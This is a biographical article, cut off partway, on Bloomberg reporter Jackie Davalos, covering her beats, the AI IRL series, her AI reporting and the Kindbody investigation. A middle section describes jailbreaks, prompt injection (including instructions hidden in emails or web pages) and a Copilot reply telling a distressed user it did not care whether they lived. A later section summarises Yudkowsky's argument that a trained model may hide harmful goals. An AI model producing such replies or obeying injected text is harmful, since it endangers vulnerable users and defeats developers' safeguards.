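# Jackie Davalos: the career of a Bloomberg technology reporter who covers artificial intelligence

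## Education, finance and the first Bloomberg beats

Jackie Davalos is a reporter at Bloomberg News in Washington, D.C., who covers technology companies, startups and venture capital. She studied accounting and finance and worked in investment before she became a journalist. She first reported on oil and metals, including gasoline prices, and then moved to technology, where she covered ride-hailing firms. From 2023 much of her work concerned companies that build or sell generative AI, such as chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or other content.

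Little biographical information about Davalos is available, and almost all of it comes from *Jackie Davalos*, her one-paragraph staff bio from Bloomberg Media.

### Education and work in finance

According to her Bloomberg Media staff bio, Davalos holds a B.S. in accounting and finance from St. John's University and a master's degree in international affairs from Columbia University. She started her career "in investment consulting and asset management in New York". Investment consultants advise pension funds and similar clients on where to invest, and asset managers invest the money. The bio doesn't include employers, job titles or years, so it is unclear how long Davalos worked in finance or whether she earned the Columbia degree before, during or after that work.

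According to her Bloomberg Media bio, Davalos covered commodities "with a focus on oil and metals markets" before technology, contributes regularly to Bloomberg Television, and has "been featured in" the magazine Bloomberg Businessweek. She speaks fluent Spanish. The bio also lists her as co-host of AI IRL, an interview series from Bloomberg Originals, the company's line of documentary and discussion programmes for streaming and television. The bio is undated, but the series appeared in 2023, so Bloomberg Media must have written or revised the text that year or later.

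The Americas Society/Council of the Americas (AS/COA), an organisation concerned with business and policy in the Western Hemisphere, has a page titled *Jackie Davalos* that repeats Bloomberg's paragraph word for word. It therefore does not independently confirm the account of her degrees and finance jobs. Nothing contradicts that account, and an employer has good reason to get such things right, but Bloomberg is the only source for it.

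### From commodities to technology, 2020 to 2021

Davalos's staff bio gives the order of her two Bloomberg beats, the subjects or sets of companies she was assigned to cover, but not when she switched. The best evidence for the date is the bylines that name her as an author of news stories.

Many of her dated stories appear on *Jackie Davalos*, Fortune's author page for her, which lists 26 stories from March 2020 to April 2025. These stories are syndicated, meaning republished from another news organisation, often under a new headline and date. Fortune republished only some of her Bloomberg stories, so gaps in the list don't necessarily mean that she published nothing in those periods. Insurance Journal's *Articles by Jackie Davalos*, a similar page at a trade publication, includes stories on a California labor ruling, a hack at Uber and the prescribing of ADHD drugs, none of which are on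 Fortune's page.

The first story on Fortune's page was syndicated with different dates and headlines. BNN Bloomberg's *'Can't even give it away'* (2020) is dated March 23 and credits only "Bloomberg News", while Fortune posted the story early on March 24 under the names of Jeffrey Bair and Davalos. The text mentions prices "on Monday afternoon", and March 23 was a Monday, so the earlier date is the better one for the reporting. BNN Bloomberg's headline and BloombergQuint's *‘Can’t Even Give It Away’* both presented dollar gasoline as a warning for the economy, while Fortune's put the fall in price first, an emphasis chosen by an editor rather than the reporters.

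The gasoline story shows that Davalos was working at Bloomberg by March 23, 2020. She may have joined some time before that, but no earlier byline has turned up, nor has any source that gives her start date.

In *‘Can’t even give it away’*, a fairly typical piece of commodities reporting, Bair and Davalos (2020) wrote that London, Kentucky, had become the first U.S. city where pump prices fell below $1 a gallon as coronavirus lockdowns stopped travel. Cheap fuel normally leads Americans to drive more, which supports demand, but now people were confined to their homes. Paul Bingham, a transportation economist at IHS Markit, told them that "the price elasticity has totally changed", referring to how much purchases respond to price. Low prices had become a symptom of a weak economy and could do little to stimulate it.

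The story also explained how falling prices reach the pump. Gasoline futures, or contracts for later delivery, had dropped 63% in New York during March, and wholesale gasoline in Chicago had sold for a record low of 20 cents a gallon. Taxes and fees add about 28 cents a gallon on average, and retail prices typically follow futures by about a week, so much of the fall had not yet reached drivers. Patrick DeHaan of the price-tracking firm GasBuddy expected the national average to go as low as $1.49 by mid-April, the lowest in 16 years.

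This is the only commodities story among the dated bylines. None of those bylines is about metals, so the staff bio is the only evidence for the metals half of the beat.

Less than six months later, on September 10, Davalos and Sebenius (2020) reported in *Russian hackers are again trying to disrupt U.S. elections, Microsoft says* that Microsoft had found groups from Russia, China and Iran stepping up attacks before the presidential election. Microsoft counted more than 200 organisations affected by a Russian-operated group it called Strontium, also known as Fancy Bear. It attributed thousands of attacks between March and September, about 150 of them successful, to a Chinese group, Zirconium. Microsoft did not name the victims of those breaches but said they had no association with the presidential campaigns.

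Most of the evidence in the story came from a blog post by Tom Burt, Microsoft's head of customer security. Davalos and Sebenius attributed to Burt the statement that security tools in Microsoft's software had stopped most of the attacks. They also cited a Reuters report on an attempted hack of a consulting firm working for Joe Biden's campaign, and warnings from two senior U.S. security officials. The officials supported the general picture of foreign interference, but Microsoft was the only source for the specific counts.

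The September 2020 story does not establish a new beat by itself, since it had two authors and reporters help out on others' subjects. Fortune's page next lists a story by Davalos ten months later, on July 21, 2021, about a nationwide strike by Uber and Lyft drivers who wanted the right to unionize. Of the 15 stories listed between that date and May 2023, 14 concern ride-hailing or food delivery, and the other covers the appointment of a new chief executive at the dating app Tinder. Davalos therefore changed beats sometime between March 2020 and July 2021, and September 2020 is a plausible but unconfirmed date.

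### Drivers, contractors and online prescriptions

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash are part of the gig economy, in which companies assign work job by job through an app. They treat their drivers as independent contractors, who lack the right to a minimum wage and overtime pay that employees in the United States generally have. Contractors also usually pay the costs of the job, and a driver's largest day-to-day cost is often fuel.

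That brought gasoline back into her reporting in 2022, this time because it was expensive. On March 7 Fortune carried her story that take-home pay for Uber and Lyft drivers was plummeting as gas prices soared. Drivers who buy their own fuel lose income when its price rises, unless fares or bonuses rise to match. Four days later she covered Uber's response, a fuel surcharge to help drivers. In June she reported that some drivers were switching to Teslas to save money on gas and increase their profit. Fortune filed the three stories under Energy, Tech and Personal Finance, which suggests how much the subject overlapped with both her old beat and her new one.

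Davalos also covered the legal dispute over whether the drivers should be contractors. She reported on a California appeals court's decision that upheld Proposition 22, the state law that treats gig workers as contractors, and struck down a lower court's ruling, according to the summary in Insurance Journal. California voters had passed the measure in 2020, and the decision came in March 2023. It was a victory for the companies, but only in California. In Massachusetts, Davalos reported in another story, a coalition with funding from Uber and others planned to revive a failed ballot initiative that would secure contractor status there.

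Other stories from the period dealt with the companies as businesses, and with the people who regulated or invested in them:

- In August 2021 New York's city council voted for a permanent cap on food delivery fees.
- In July 2022 Uber settled a Justice Department lawsuit over wait fees, which the department considered discriminatory toward disabled passengers.
- A group of Lyft shareholders asked for stronger safety protections for drivers, a change in the company's voting structure and annual elections for directors. The group, SOC Investment Group, represents pension funds that hold shares.
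- Uber shut down its internal Slack messaging while it investigated a hacker's claim to have reached sensitive company data.

Her November 2021 story on Uber's results came closest to the subject of her first degree. Uber's revenue had risen 72%, but the company reported a loss, which Fortune's headline attributed to a $3.2 billion writedown of its stake in Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. A writedown reduces the value of an asset in a company's accounts. It can turn a quarter's profit into a loss even if the company sells just as many rides, so a reader who saw only the loss would have misjudged how the business itself was doing.

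The beat was also wider than Fortune's selection suggests. One of the stories in Insurance Journal covers the prescribing of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) through telehealth, or medical care by video or phone. Davalos reported that the largest online mental health startup had tightened its prescription practices. Medical professionals had argued that the company's aggressive social media marketing and its workplace culture together made some addictive medications too easy to get. Some other firms were also reconsidering the drugs.

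The difficulty in that story comes from conflicting incentives, because a startup that sells consultations online has a commercial reason to recruit patients quickly and keep them, while a clinician has to be free to refuse a prescription. Drivers' pay doesn't raise quite the same problem, but both subjects fit the coverage of startups and technology companies described in Davalos's staff bio. She later returned to the business of medicine in her investigation of the fertility company Kindbody. Insurance Journal's page has no dates, but it appears to run from newest to oldest, which would place the telehealth story before the California ruling of March 2023.

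The last ride-hailing story on Davalos's Fortune page, from May 2023, covers Lyft's decision to end carpool rides. The first headline there to mention AI is from July 31, on a story about investors' enthusiasm for technology stocks. She was still covering delivery companies in August, when she shared a byline on the grocery service Instacart's filing to sell shares to the public. By September she was reporting on Microsoft again.

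## The interview series AI IRL, 2023

Davalos and Nate Lanxon, a British technology editor at Bloomberg, hosted AI IRL ("in real life"), a Bloomberg Originals studio series in which they interviewed people about AI. Episodes lasted about 24 minutes. Season 1 ran from April to July 2023 and season 2 from October to December. The series is the earliest sustained work on AI in her record, and it appears in her staff bio.

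Bloomberg announced the series on February 1, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Originals Launches as New Brand for Exclusive, Premium Video Programming* (2023), the company promised guests from "the forefront of this technology" and persuasive critics. On April 18, the day before the premiere, Bloomberg Media (2023) presented AI IRL as part of a wider expansion of its AI coverage that also included newsletter editions about AI, sessions at a June conference and an issue of Businessweek. No source records how Bloomberg chose the two hosts or how they divided the work of finding guests and writing questions.

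### Twelve episodes or thirteen

The April press release described a "12-episode streaming series", but TV Guide's *AI IRL Season 1 Episodes* lists 13, one every Wednesday from April 19 to July 19 except July 5. TheTVDB, a volunteer-edited television database, also gives 12 in its summary of the series but lists 13 in its season 1 table. Episode Calendar has 13 too, but it adds little because it takes its data from TheTVDB. Tubi, which streams the series, is a better source, and its page *AI IRL* (2023) numbers the last episode of the season 13.

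Thirteen is therefore almost certainly right. Bloomberg gave the lower number before the first episode came out, when it could only have been a plan, and later summaries seem to have copied it. It is unclear which episode was the extra one.

No transcript of any episode has turned up, so the main evidence for their content is Bloomberg's episode descriptions, which listings sites and streaming services reprint. These short, promotional descriptions give the subject, the guests and sometimes a guest's position. They contain almost nothing about the hosts' views, and an interviewer's question is not evidence of an opinion. The guest lists can also be wrong. For the last episode of season 1, about the next hundred years, Episode Calendar lists the futurists Amy Webb, Sinead Bovell and Kevin Kelly, while Tubi lists Jason Silva instead of Kelly.

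### Sentience, war and the companies in charge

The first episode, on April 19, was about whether machines can become sentient. One of the three guests was Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who had lost his job at Google the previous summer after claiming that one of its AI systems was sentient. According to Episode Calendar's description, Lemoine said on the programme that going public had started conversations about regulation and led to greater transparency.

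Nine days after the episode, *A.I. needs ‘a new space in our world,’ says fired Google engineer* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google had accused Lemoine of "anthropomorphizing" conversational models and had said the evidence did not support his claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claims "nonsense on stilts". Marcus thought such systems work with the order of words and do not understand their meanings. If so, a fluent sentence about feelings would be poor evidence that the system has any. Lemoine held to his position and told the magazine Futurism that he believed AI systems could suffer and experience joy.

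The other two guests drew on research on people. David Eagleman, a neuroscientist who advised the television series Westworld, argued that it was important to discuss whether AI could develop consciousness. Alison Gopnik, a child psychologist, explained why the way babies and young children interact with the world provides a blueprint for AI. A chatbot learns mostly from text that people have written, whereas a child also learns by trying things and seeing what happens. Bloomberg's description doesn't show whether Eagleman or Gopnik accepted Lemoine's claim.

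On May 3 the subject was war. Apple TV's *AI IRL* (2023) lists three guests:

- Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the military technology company Anduril Industries
- Kathleen Fisher, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency
- Brett Wilkins, an activist and writer

The discussion was about how AI is changing the battlefield, where armed forces and their contractors want to use it alongside existing technology. The guests were a supplier, a government researcher and an activist, but the description doesn't include their arguments.

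A week later the hosts interviewed Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta AI. The episode's premise was that power in AI had moved over ten years from universities to subsidiaries of large technology companies, and its subject was who makes the decisions there. Bloomberg advertised it as "an insider's account". Hassabis and Pineau could describe those decisions first-hand, but they were also describing their own work, and there was no outside guest to contradict them. TV Guide lists the episode as "Rewriting the Rules", and Tubi lists it as "How Google and Meta Are Racing Toward an AI Future".

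The June 14 episode, "Investment + Regulation", was closer to Davalos's earlier reporting on Uber and its regulators. It covered the dispute between business leaders, who often say that regulation stifles innovation, and some lawmakers, who reply that AI is advancing too fast to go unregulated. The guests were Don Beyer, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives, Brittan Heller, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, and James Cham, a venture capitalist at Bloomberg Beta. Cham had a tie to the broadcaster because his firm invests Bloomberg's own money in startups.

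The rest of the season covered space and then medicine, teaching, art and science fiction. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only guest on the space episode. An episode on companionship featured Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the chatbot company Replika, and the Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet. In the same half-hour episode, James Arrowood of Alcor, a company that freezes bodies in the hope of reviving them, discussed how AI might help preserve human organs.

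### "The Alignment Problem"

Two episodes near the end of the season dealt directly with the risks of AI. The first, on June 28, took its title from *The Alignment Problem*, a book by Brian Christian, one of the guests.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. It is difficult because developers train a modern AI system on examples, or reward it for results that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The system can learn something that fits the examples or the score but isn't what the developers wanted.

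The episode focused on bias. According to TheTVDB's description of *The Alignment Problem*, the danger was that AI would repeat and amplify the prejudices of its human creators, and the question for the guests was whether anyone can avoid this. For example, a bank might train a system on its past lending decisions to identify people who will repay. If its staff used to turn away reliable applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the system will learn to do the same. It may then spread the mistake more widely by handling far more applications than the staff did.

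Bias of this kind is one case of misalignment, since the bank wanted good borrowers but got a system that copied the bank's own habits. The summary of Christian's interview with AI Podcast lists biased data as one of several causes of the problem, along with using a dataset out of context. *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a long podcast interview with Christian, also covered topics such as curiosity, imitation and uncertainty in AI systems. A viewer who relied on Bloomberg's description alone would have had too narrow an idea of the subject.

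The other guests were Renee Cummings, an AI ethicist and criminologist, and Alex Hanna, the director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Hanna studies the labour behind the data used in AI systems, and how that data worsens inequalities of race, gender and class. Six weeks after the episode, Hanna (2023) argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that good regulation needs research into harms that AI already causes, and dismissed much of the talk about existential risk as "glorified press releases". It is not known whether Hanna made the same argument on AI IRL. The next guest was one of the best-known people who hold the opposing view.

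### The interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the only guest in the interview Bloomberg released on July 12 under the title "The Only Winner of an AI Arms Race Will Be AI". He has argued for about two decades that hostile AI could cause a mass extinction, and he founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem.

According to TheTVDB's description of the episode, Yudkowsky argued that AI is a grave threat to civilisation, that countries desperately need to cooperate to crack down on bad actors, and that humanity's chance of surviving AI is slim. Bloomberg's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Are Gaining Traction in Silicon Valley* (2023), a news story from the following day, reports him saying in the episode that people are not ready and don't know what they are doing, "and I think we're all going to die".

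The story placed Yudkowsky at the fringe of an extreme group that considers extinction the "inevitable result" of developing advanced AI. That is a stronger claim than a slim chance of survival. The two claims are consistent if he expects extinction should development continue, and sees a slim chance that governments will stop it.

BNN Bloomberg credited the story only to "Bloomberg News", as it had with the gasoline story in 2020. Davalos may have worked on this story, but there is no evidence that she did.

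In a TED talk the same year, Yudkowsky gave some of his reasons for expecting AI to be so dangerous, which neither the description nor the news story includes. Developers commonly train a system by having people, or another AI system, approve or reject what it does. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he argued that this does not produce a mind that wants good things in a way that carries over to new situations, especially once the AI is smarter than its trainers. A system could earn approval throughout training and still have goals that lead it to do something terrible later. He added that nobody had anything resembling a real engineering plan for survival.

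That argument explains the episode's title. If no one knows how to align an AI that is smarter than people, it doesn't matter which country builds it first, because the winner can't control it either. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in the TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful systems. Someone who thinks careful developers can solve alignment has much more reason to care who builds such an AI first, so the disagreement over racing depends largely on how hard alignment is.

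MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarizes the interview differently from Bloomberg, saying that Yudkowsky makes the case for "international coordination to shut down frontier AI development", that is, development of the most advanced systems. A shutdown would stop respectable companies too, which a crackdown on bad actors would not. MIRI's summary is probably more accurate, because a shutdown is closer to what Yudkowsky had written in TIME and MIRI is likely to know its founder's position.

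In the newsletter, MIRI first listed the interview as recent, but it added a correction on July 15, 2024, saying the interview had come out the year before.

The interview was one of many that Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave in this period. MIRI wrote in October 2023 that it had shifted its focus that year toward "broad public communication", and cited the TED talk and the TIME essay as examples. Davalos and Lanxon's interview therefore mostly recorded a case that Yudkowsky was already making to the public.

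Hanna's objection to arguments like Yudkowsky's is mainly about evidence and priorities. Researchers can already count the people a biased system has wrongly refused, while extinction from AI is still a prediction. That is a good reason to regulate the existing harms, but it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's argument about training is correct. In 2024, MIRI's newsletter quoted Yudkowsky's view that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from the project of making banks' AI systems lend fairly. AI IRL covered both under the heading of alignment, two weeks apart.

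### Season 2

Season 2 began on October 4, 2023. Bloomberg Media (2023) announced it in September as a "studio-based discussion show" with a different theme each week. Next TV's *Bloomberg Adds New Original Shows* repeated the company's description and noted that episodes of Bloomberg's shows also appeared on YouTube.

Episode Calendar lists 12 weekly episodes of *AI IRL*, the last on December 20. Several were about politics. The season opened with disinformation, and two weeks later the hosts asked whether the 2024 elections would be safe from AI. In November they discussed the rivalry between the United States and China. Nick Clegg, a former British politician who represented Meta, and Jaron Lanier, whom Bloomberg introduced as one of Silicon Valley's original utopians, each had their own episode. Later episodes were about religion, jobs and music, and about whether AI's possible help against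 climate change justifies the power and resources it uses.

Only the finale's description attributes a position to the hosts. In that episode, Davalos and Lanxon set out to debunk the assumption that advanced robotics and AI software are the same thing. That is a point about definitions, since a robot can work without AI and most AI software has no body. It doesn't show what they think about the risks or benefits of either.

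TheTVDB credits each host with 14 of the 25 episodes. That figure is too low, because the site's credits stop on December 6 and Bloomberg's description of the December 13 episode names both hosts.

Bloomberg appears to have stopped making *AI IRL* after December 2023, though no announcement of its end has turned up. TheTVDB and TV Guide list no third season, and Tubi still listed only two seasons in 2026.

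## Reporting on Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI companies

Davalos's written stories on AI run from July 31, 2023, shortly after the first season of AI IRL ended, to April 28, 2025, the latest byline found. Most are about Microsoft or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The two companies were partners, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

The first, *Over 75% of investors are hyped about tech stocks because of A.I* (Davalos, 2023), covered a survey of Bloomberg readers. Of the 514 respondents, 77% planned to increase their holdings of technology stocks or keep them steady over the next six months. But half were not inclined to pay for AI tools themselves, and 64% did not expect AI to perform core parts of their job within three years. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, thought the short-term excitement was excessive.

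Fortune's headline is stronger than these numbers support. The story groups investors who planned to keep their shares with those who planned to buy more, and people who keep their shares aren't necessarily excited about them. The respondents were Bloomberg readers who chose to take part, so they may not represent investors in general. The gap between share prices and willingness to pay is more informative. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, traded at about 25 times estimated earnings, compared with a ten-year average of almost 21. Its buyers were counting on profits that AI products had not yet brought in.

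### Microsoft's agreement with the unions

Fortune's author page lists two Microsoft stories by Davalos from the autumn of 2023, neither about AI. In September she and Dina Bass reported the departure of the product chief who had led the company's tablet and mixed-reality businesses. In October she shared a byline with the Associated Press on a story about the IRS's claim that Microsoft owed $28.9 billion in back taxes.

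In December, *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI* (Davalos and Eidelson, 2023) reported an agreement between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Microsoft (2023) announced the partnership on December 11 and called it the first of its kind between a labor organisation and a technology company to focus on AI. Microsoft would share information about AI with labor leaders and workers, and consider workers' views when developing the technology. The partners would also try to shape public policy on workers' technology skills and needs.

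Those aims are broad, and a union would find it hard to prove that Microsoft had broken them. Davalos and Eidelson also reported more specific terms. The agreement included a template for "neutrality" terms, which would make it easier for unions to organise at Microsoft. An employer that accepts neutrality typically promises not to campaign against a union while staff decide whether to join. Microsoft had also agreed to include language on its use of AI in a contract covering its video game studio ZeniMax, where it was negotiating with the Communications Workers of America.

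Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that AI might displace some jobs but said the goal was to enhance the way people work. The word "historic" in the headline reflected the view of Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO president, who had just made the deal. The story connected AI with labor organizing, which Davalos had covered earlier in her reporting on Uber and Lyft drivers who wanted the right to unionize.

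### Copilot's replies and Microsoft's filters

In February 2024 Davalos and Bass reported that Microsoft was investigating replies from Copilot, the chatbot it was building into Windows, Office and other products (*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, Davalos and Bass, 2024). Users had called the replies bizarre, disturbing and in some cases harmful. A user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder received a reply saying that Copilot didn't care whether the user lived or died, and Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, received mixed messages about suicide.

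Microsoft attributed the replies to users deliberately trying to fool the chatbot. AI researchers call this prompt injection, which means giving a chatbot text designed to make it ignore its developer's rules. A spokesperson said the problem involved a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people using Copilot as intended would not experience it. The company had strengthened its filters in response.

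Fraser denied having tricked Copilot and said his approach had not been "particularly sneaky or tricky". As Davalos and Bass describe the exchange, he asked a direct question that someone in distress might ask. If that is right, Microsoft's explanation doesn't fit his case, and a filter for trickery would not have prevented the reply. The other user did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so Microsoft's explanation is harder to judge for that user.

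Microsoft had faced a similar problem a year earlier, when the chatbot in its Bing search engine gave long, odd and highly personal replies. The company then temporarily limited the length of conversations and made the chatbot refuse certain questions.

In March Davalos alone wrote a follow-up, *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff* (Davalos, 2024). Microsoft was adding safety tools to Azure AI Studio, a service developers use to build their own AI assistants. One set of tools, called "prompt shields", would detect and block suspicious inputs in real time. Another feature would alert users when a model made something up.

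Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, told Davalos that attempts to manipulate chatbots were increasing as more people used them and learned the techniques. Bird said Microsoft and OpenAI were building protections into the models, but "you can't rely on the model alone". She called jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, "an inherent weakness of the model technology".

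If training can't make a model refuse reliably, developers have good reason to put a separate filter in front of it. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The story gives no figures for missed attacks or wrongly blocked requests, and it quotes only Bird. It also repeats Microsoft's explanation of the February replies but omits Fraser's denial.

The story also misleadingly defines "indirect" prompt injection as putting malicious instructions into a model's training data. The term usually refers to instructions hidden in something the model reads while in use, such as an email or a web page. The difference matters because an attacker who can send an email doesn't need access to the training data.

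### Whether customers would pay

In April 2024 Davalos returned to the question of demand for AI products, which the 2023 survey had raised. *Alphabet and Microsoft's revenue surge sends a clear message to investors* (Love and Davalos, 2024), written with Julia Love, covered quarterly results that far exceeded Wall Street's estimates. Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and software, made a profit of $900 million, compared with the roughly $672 million analysts had expected. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer of Google's owner, Alphabet, cited "an increasing contribution from our AI solutions".

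Sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, rose 31%. Love and Davalos wrote that AI accounted for about 7% of that increase, but Microsoft had attributed seven of the 31 percentage points to AI, which is more than a fifth of the growth.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that almost 60% of Fortune 500 companies were using Copilot, for which Microsoft charged an extra $30 a month. His figure suggests more willingness to pay than the survey had found, but the two aren't directly comparable. Large companies often try a product with a few employees first, and the figure doesn't show how many people at each company had Copilot.

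Higher sales also don't show that the investment had paid for itself. Alphabet spent $12 billion on capital expenditures in the quarter, roughly twice as much as a year earlier, and Microsoft spent $14 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was more cautious than the headline and said in an interview that it was "still early in the long-term AI monetization opportunity".

### OpenAI's open letter and its request to the White House

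Between the two stories on manipulated chatbots, Davalos had the sole byline on *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly* (Davalos, 2024), published on March 4, 2024. The venture capitalist Ron Conway and his firm, SV Angel, started the letter, which Salesforce, Hugging Face, Scale AI and dozens of other companies also signed. The letter compared AI to the printing press and electricity, and described a "collective responsibility" to increase its benefits and reduce its risks.

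Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he was "excited for the spirit of this letter". Davalos noted that the letter listed no specific actions. Without them, nobody could later check whether a company had kept its word. She contrasted the letter with one from May 2023, also signed by Altman, that warned AI could lead to human extinction.

Days earlier, Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had put profit ahead of its founding mission to benefit humanity. OpenAI said in an internal memo that it "categorically disagrees" with the lawsuit. Fortune's headline linked the lawsuit to OpenAI's signing, but the story contains no evidence that one led to the other.

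On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration 15 pages of policy suggestions in response to a White House request for public input on a national AI plan. Insurance Journal's author page lists a story about the suggestions under Davalos's name. The syndicated text has no byline, so she may have had co-authors.

According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI wanted the administration to consider giving large and small companies relief from state AI rules. In return, the companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models. OpenAI argued that the hundreds of AI-related bills pending in the states could slow American progress as competition from China grew.

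Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, explained in an interview how the exchange might work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government group, could be the main point of contact for AI companies. Companies that worked with it to review their models could receive liability protections, including "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security", meaning that federal law would override state rules on the security of the most advanced models.

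Lehane said that "the state stuff" would not be anywhere near as good as federal oversight. His argument has some merit, because a national body can hire specialists that most states can't, and a small company may struggle to follow many different sets of rules. But under OpenAI's offer, companies could choose whether to join the federal reviews, whereas state laws are binding. The story also noted that there was little federal legislation on AI, so an override could have removed state requirements without replacing them with binding federal ones.

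It is less clear how much state regulation the plan would have preempted, because the passage on preemption concerns the security of frontier models, while many of the state proposals dealt with other subjects, such as deepfakes and biased AI systems. The story quotes only Lehane and includes no reply from a state legislator or a critic of the plan.

Whether federal law would override state AI laws was still unsettled in late 2026. The White House was negotiating with Congress in June to override some of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and The Next Web reported in October that a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would also do so.

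In 2025 OpenAI also asked for government support for AI infrastructure and access to government-held data, which Lehane said could include health-care information. It wanted copyright reform that would protect its ability to train models on copyrighted work under fair use. If Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost fair use, it argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI had a direct financial interest in that argument because it was facing copyright lawsuits over its training data.

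### UPS and Figure AI

The latest story found is *UPS in talks with startup Figure AI to deploy humanoid robots* (Davalos, 2025), published under her sole byline on April 28, 2025. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter said the two companies had begun discussing a partnership the previous year. It was unclear what work the robots would do. In February, Figure had posted a 90-second video of its robot sorting small parcels beside a conveyor belt.

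Neither UPS nor Figure confirmed the talks. UPS would not discuss "specific or potential vendor partners" but said it regularly explored technologies including robotics, and Figure declined to comment. The story relied on unnamed sources, while Davalos's other AI stories mostly started from public statements, published documents or company results.

The story also gave reasons for caution about Figure. Bloomberg had reported in February that the startup was in talks to raise $1.5 billion at a $39.5 billion valuation. More recently, some people had questioned whether Figure had exaggerated its work with the carmaker BMW.

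### Whether AI was her beat

There is no known announcement that Bloomberg assigned Davalos to an AI beat. Her Bloomberg Media staff bio lists her subjects as technology companies, startups and venture capital, and mentions AI only in the title of AI IRL. The bio is undated, so it is unclear whether her assignment changed later.

Her bylines show that AI became a growing share of her work. Fortune's page lists 17 stories from before July 31, 2023, and none of their headlines mentions AI. Of the nine stories from that date onward, six are about AI companies or investment in AI. Some of the increase may reflect Fortune's choices, because its editors had more reason to republish AI stories after ChatGPT became popular. But the page also leaves out relevant stories, including the one on Microsoft and the unions, which the trade publication Treasury & Risk carried.

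Much of this record would also fit an assignment to cover Microsoft. Six of the seven dated stories found from September 2023 to April 2024 were wholly or partly about the company, including the two on its product chief and its taxes. A reporter covering Microsoft in those months would often have written about AI, even if AI was not her formal beat. The stories on OpenAI and Figure also fit the bio's description, since both companies were startups.

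No byline or notice of a new job after April 2025 has turned up. Fortune's page still listed nothing newer in November 2026, but it also lists nothing between April 2024 and April 2025, when the story on OpenAI's request to the White House came out.

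## The Kindbody investigation and podcast

Davalos's longest known project is about Kindbody, a chain of fertility clinics. Between October and December 2023 she published three articles about the startup, which had raised more than $300 million, and in September 2025 she hosted a five-episode podcast about it. The articles overlapped with season 2 of AI IRL, and the last came out two days after the season's finale. She was therefore still reporting on startups in other industries as AI became a larger part of her work.

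Kindbody mainly offers egg freezing and in vitro fertilization (IVF). In IVF, a patient injects hormones, a doctor retrieves eggs, and embryologists fertilize them in a laboratory. A doctor then transfers an embryo to the uterus. Clinics can freeze any remaining embryos, so a patient depends on the laboratory to label, store and thaw them correctly.

Davalos described the company's history in Bloomberg's *A Fertility Startup Is Having Some Growing Pains* (2023), an episode of the daily podcast The Big Take. Gina Bartasi, who had already started two fertility businesses, founded Kindbody in 2018. The company made its clinics look like spas to attract women in their twenties and thirties, and also sold treatment through employers such as Walmart. Most fertility startups avoid running clinics because laboratories are expensive to build and staff, but Kindbody owned its clinics and argued that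 this lowered costs and let it control quality. By October 2023 it had 33 clinics and was preparing to go public.

### The three articles of 2023

Bloomberg published the first article, *Embryo Errors, Flooded Clinics: Kindbody and IVF's Risky Business*, on October 13, 2023, according to Scott's *Kindbody and Bloomberg*, a summary of the coverage for the trade publication Inside Reproductive Health. Bartasi's reply supports the date, because she wrote that the article appeared on the Friday before an industry conference, and October 13 was a Friday. Insurance Journal syndicated the article as *Flooded Clinics, Embryo Mix-ups: The Risk Management of In Vitro Fertilization*, which omits Kindbody's name and emphasises risk management.

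Scott also reports that Davalos joined Bloomberg in January 2020, two months before her earliest known byline.

Davalos had been reporting on health technology, including telehealth, and on how investors' priorities can conflict with patient care. She became curious about Kindbody after seeing its advertisements on Instagram and TikTok. A former employee who had commented about the company on Reddit then told her to look into its laboratories. She told Scott that the investigation turned out to be bigger than she had expected.

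The first article drew on interviews with about three dozen current and former employees and patients. Davalos spoke to doctors, nurse practitioners and laboratory staff, and to people in finance, sales and marketing. Privacy law prevented clinical staff from identifying patients, so she spent months tracing people who had left reviews on Yelp, Google and Reddit. Some did not want to revisit a mistake because they had eventually had a baby.

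Interviews like these can establish that particular errors happened, especially when staff and patients describe the same event, but not how common the errors were. Dissatisfied patients are more likely to write reviews, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

### Errors in the laboratories

Two current and a dozen former employees told Davalos that Kindbody had mislabelled, lost or accidentally destroyed embryos at four clinics over three years. In three separate incidents, staff at its clinic near Bryant Park in New York thawed the wrong embryo, dropped another, and destroyed a third by leaving it at room temperature.

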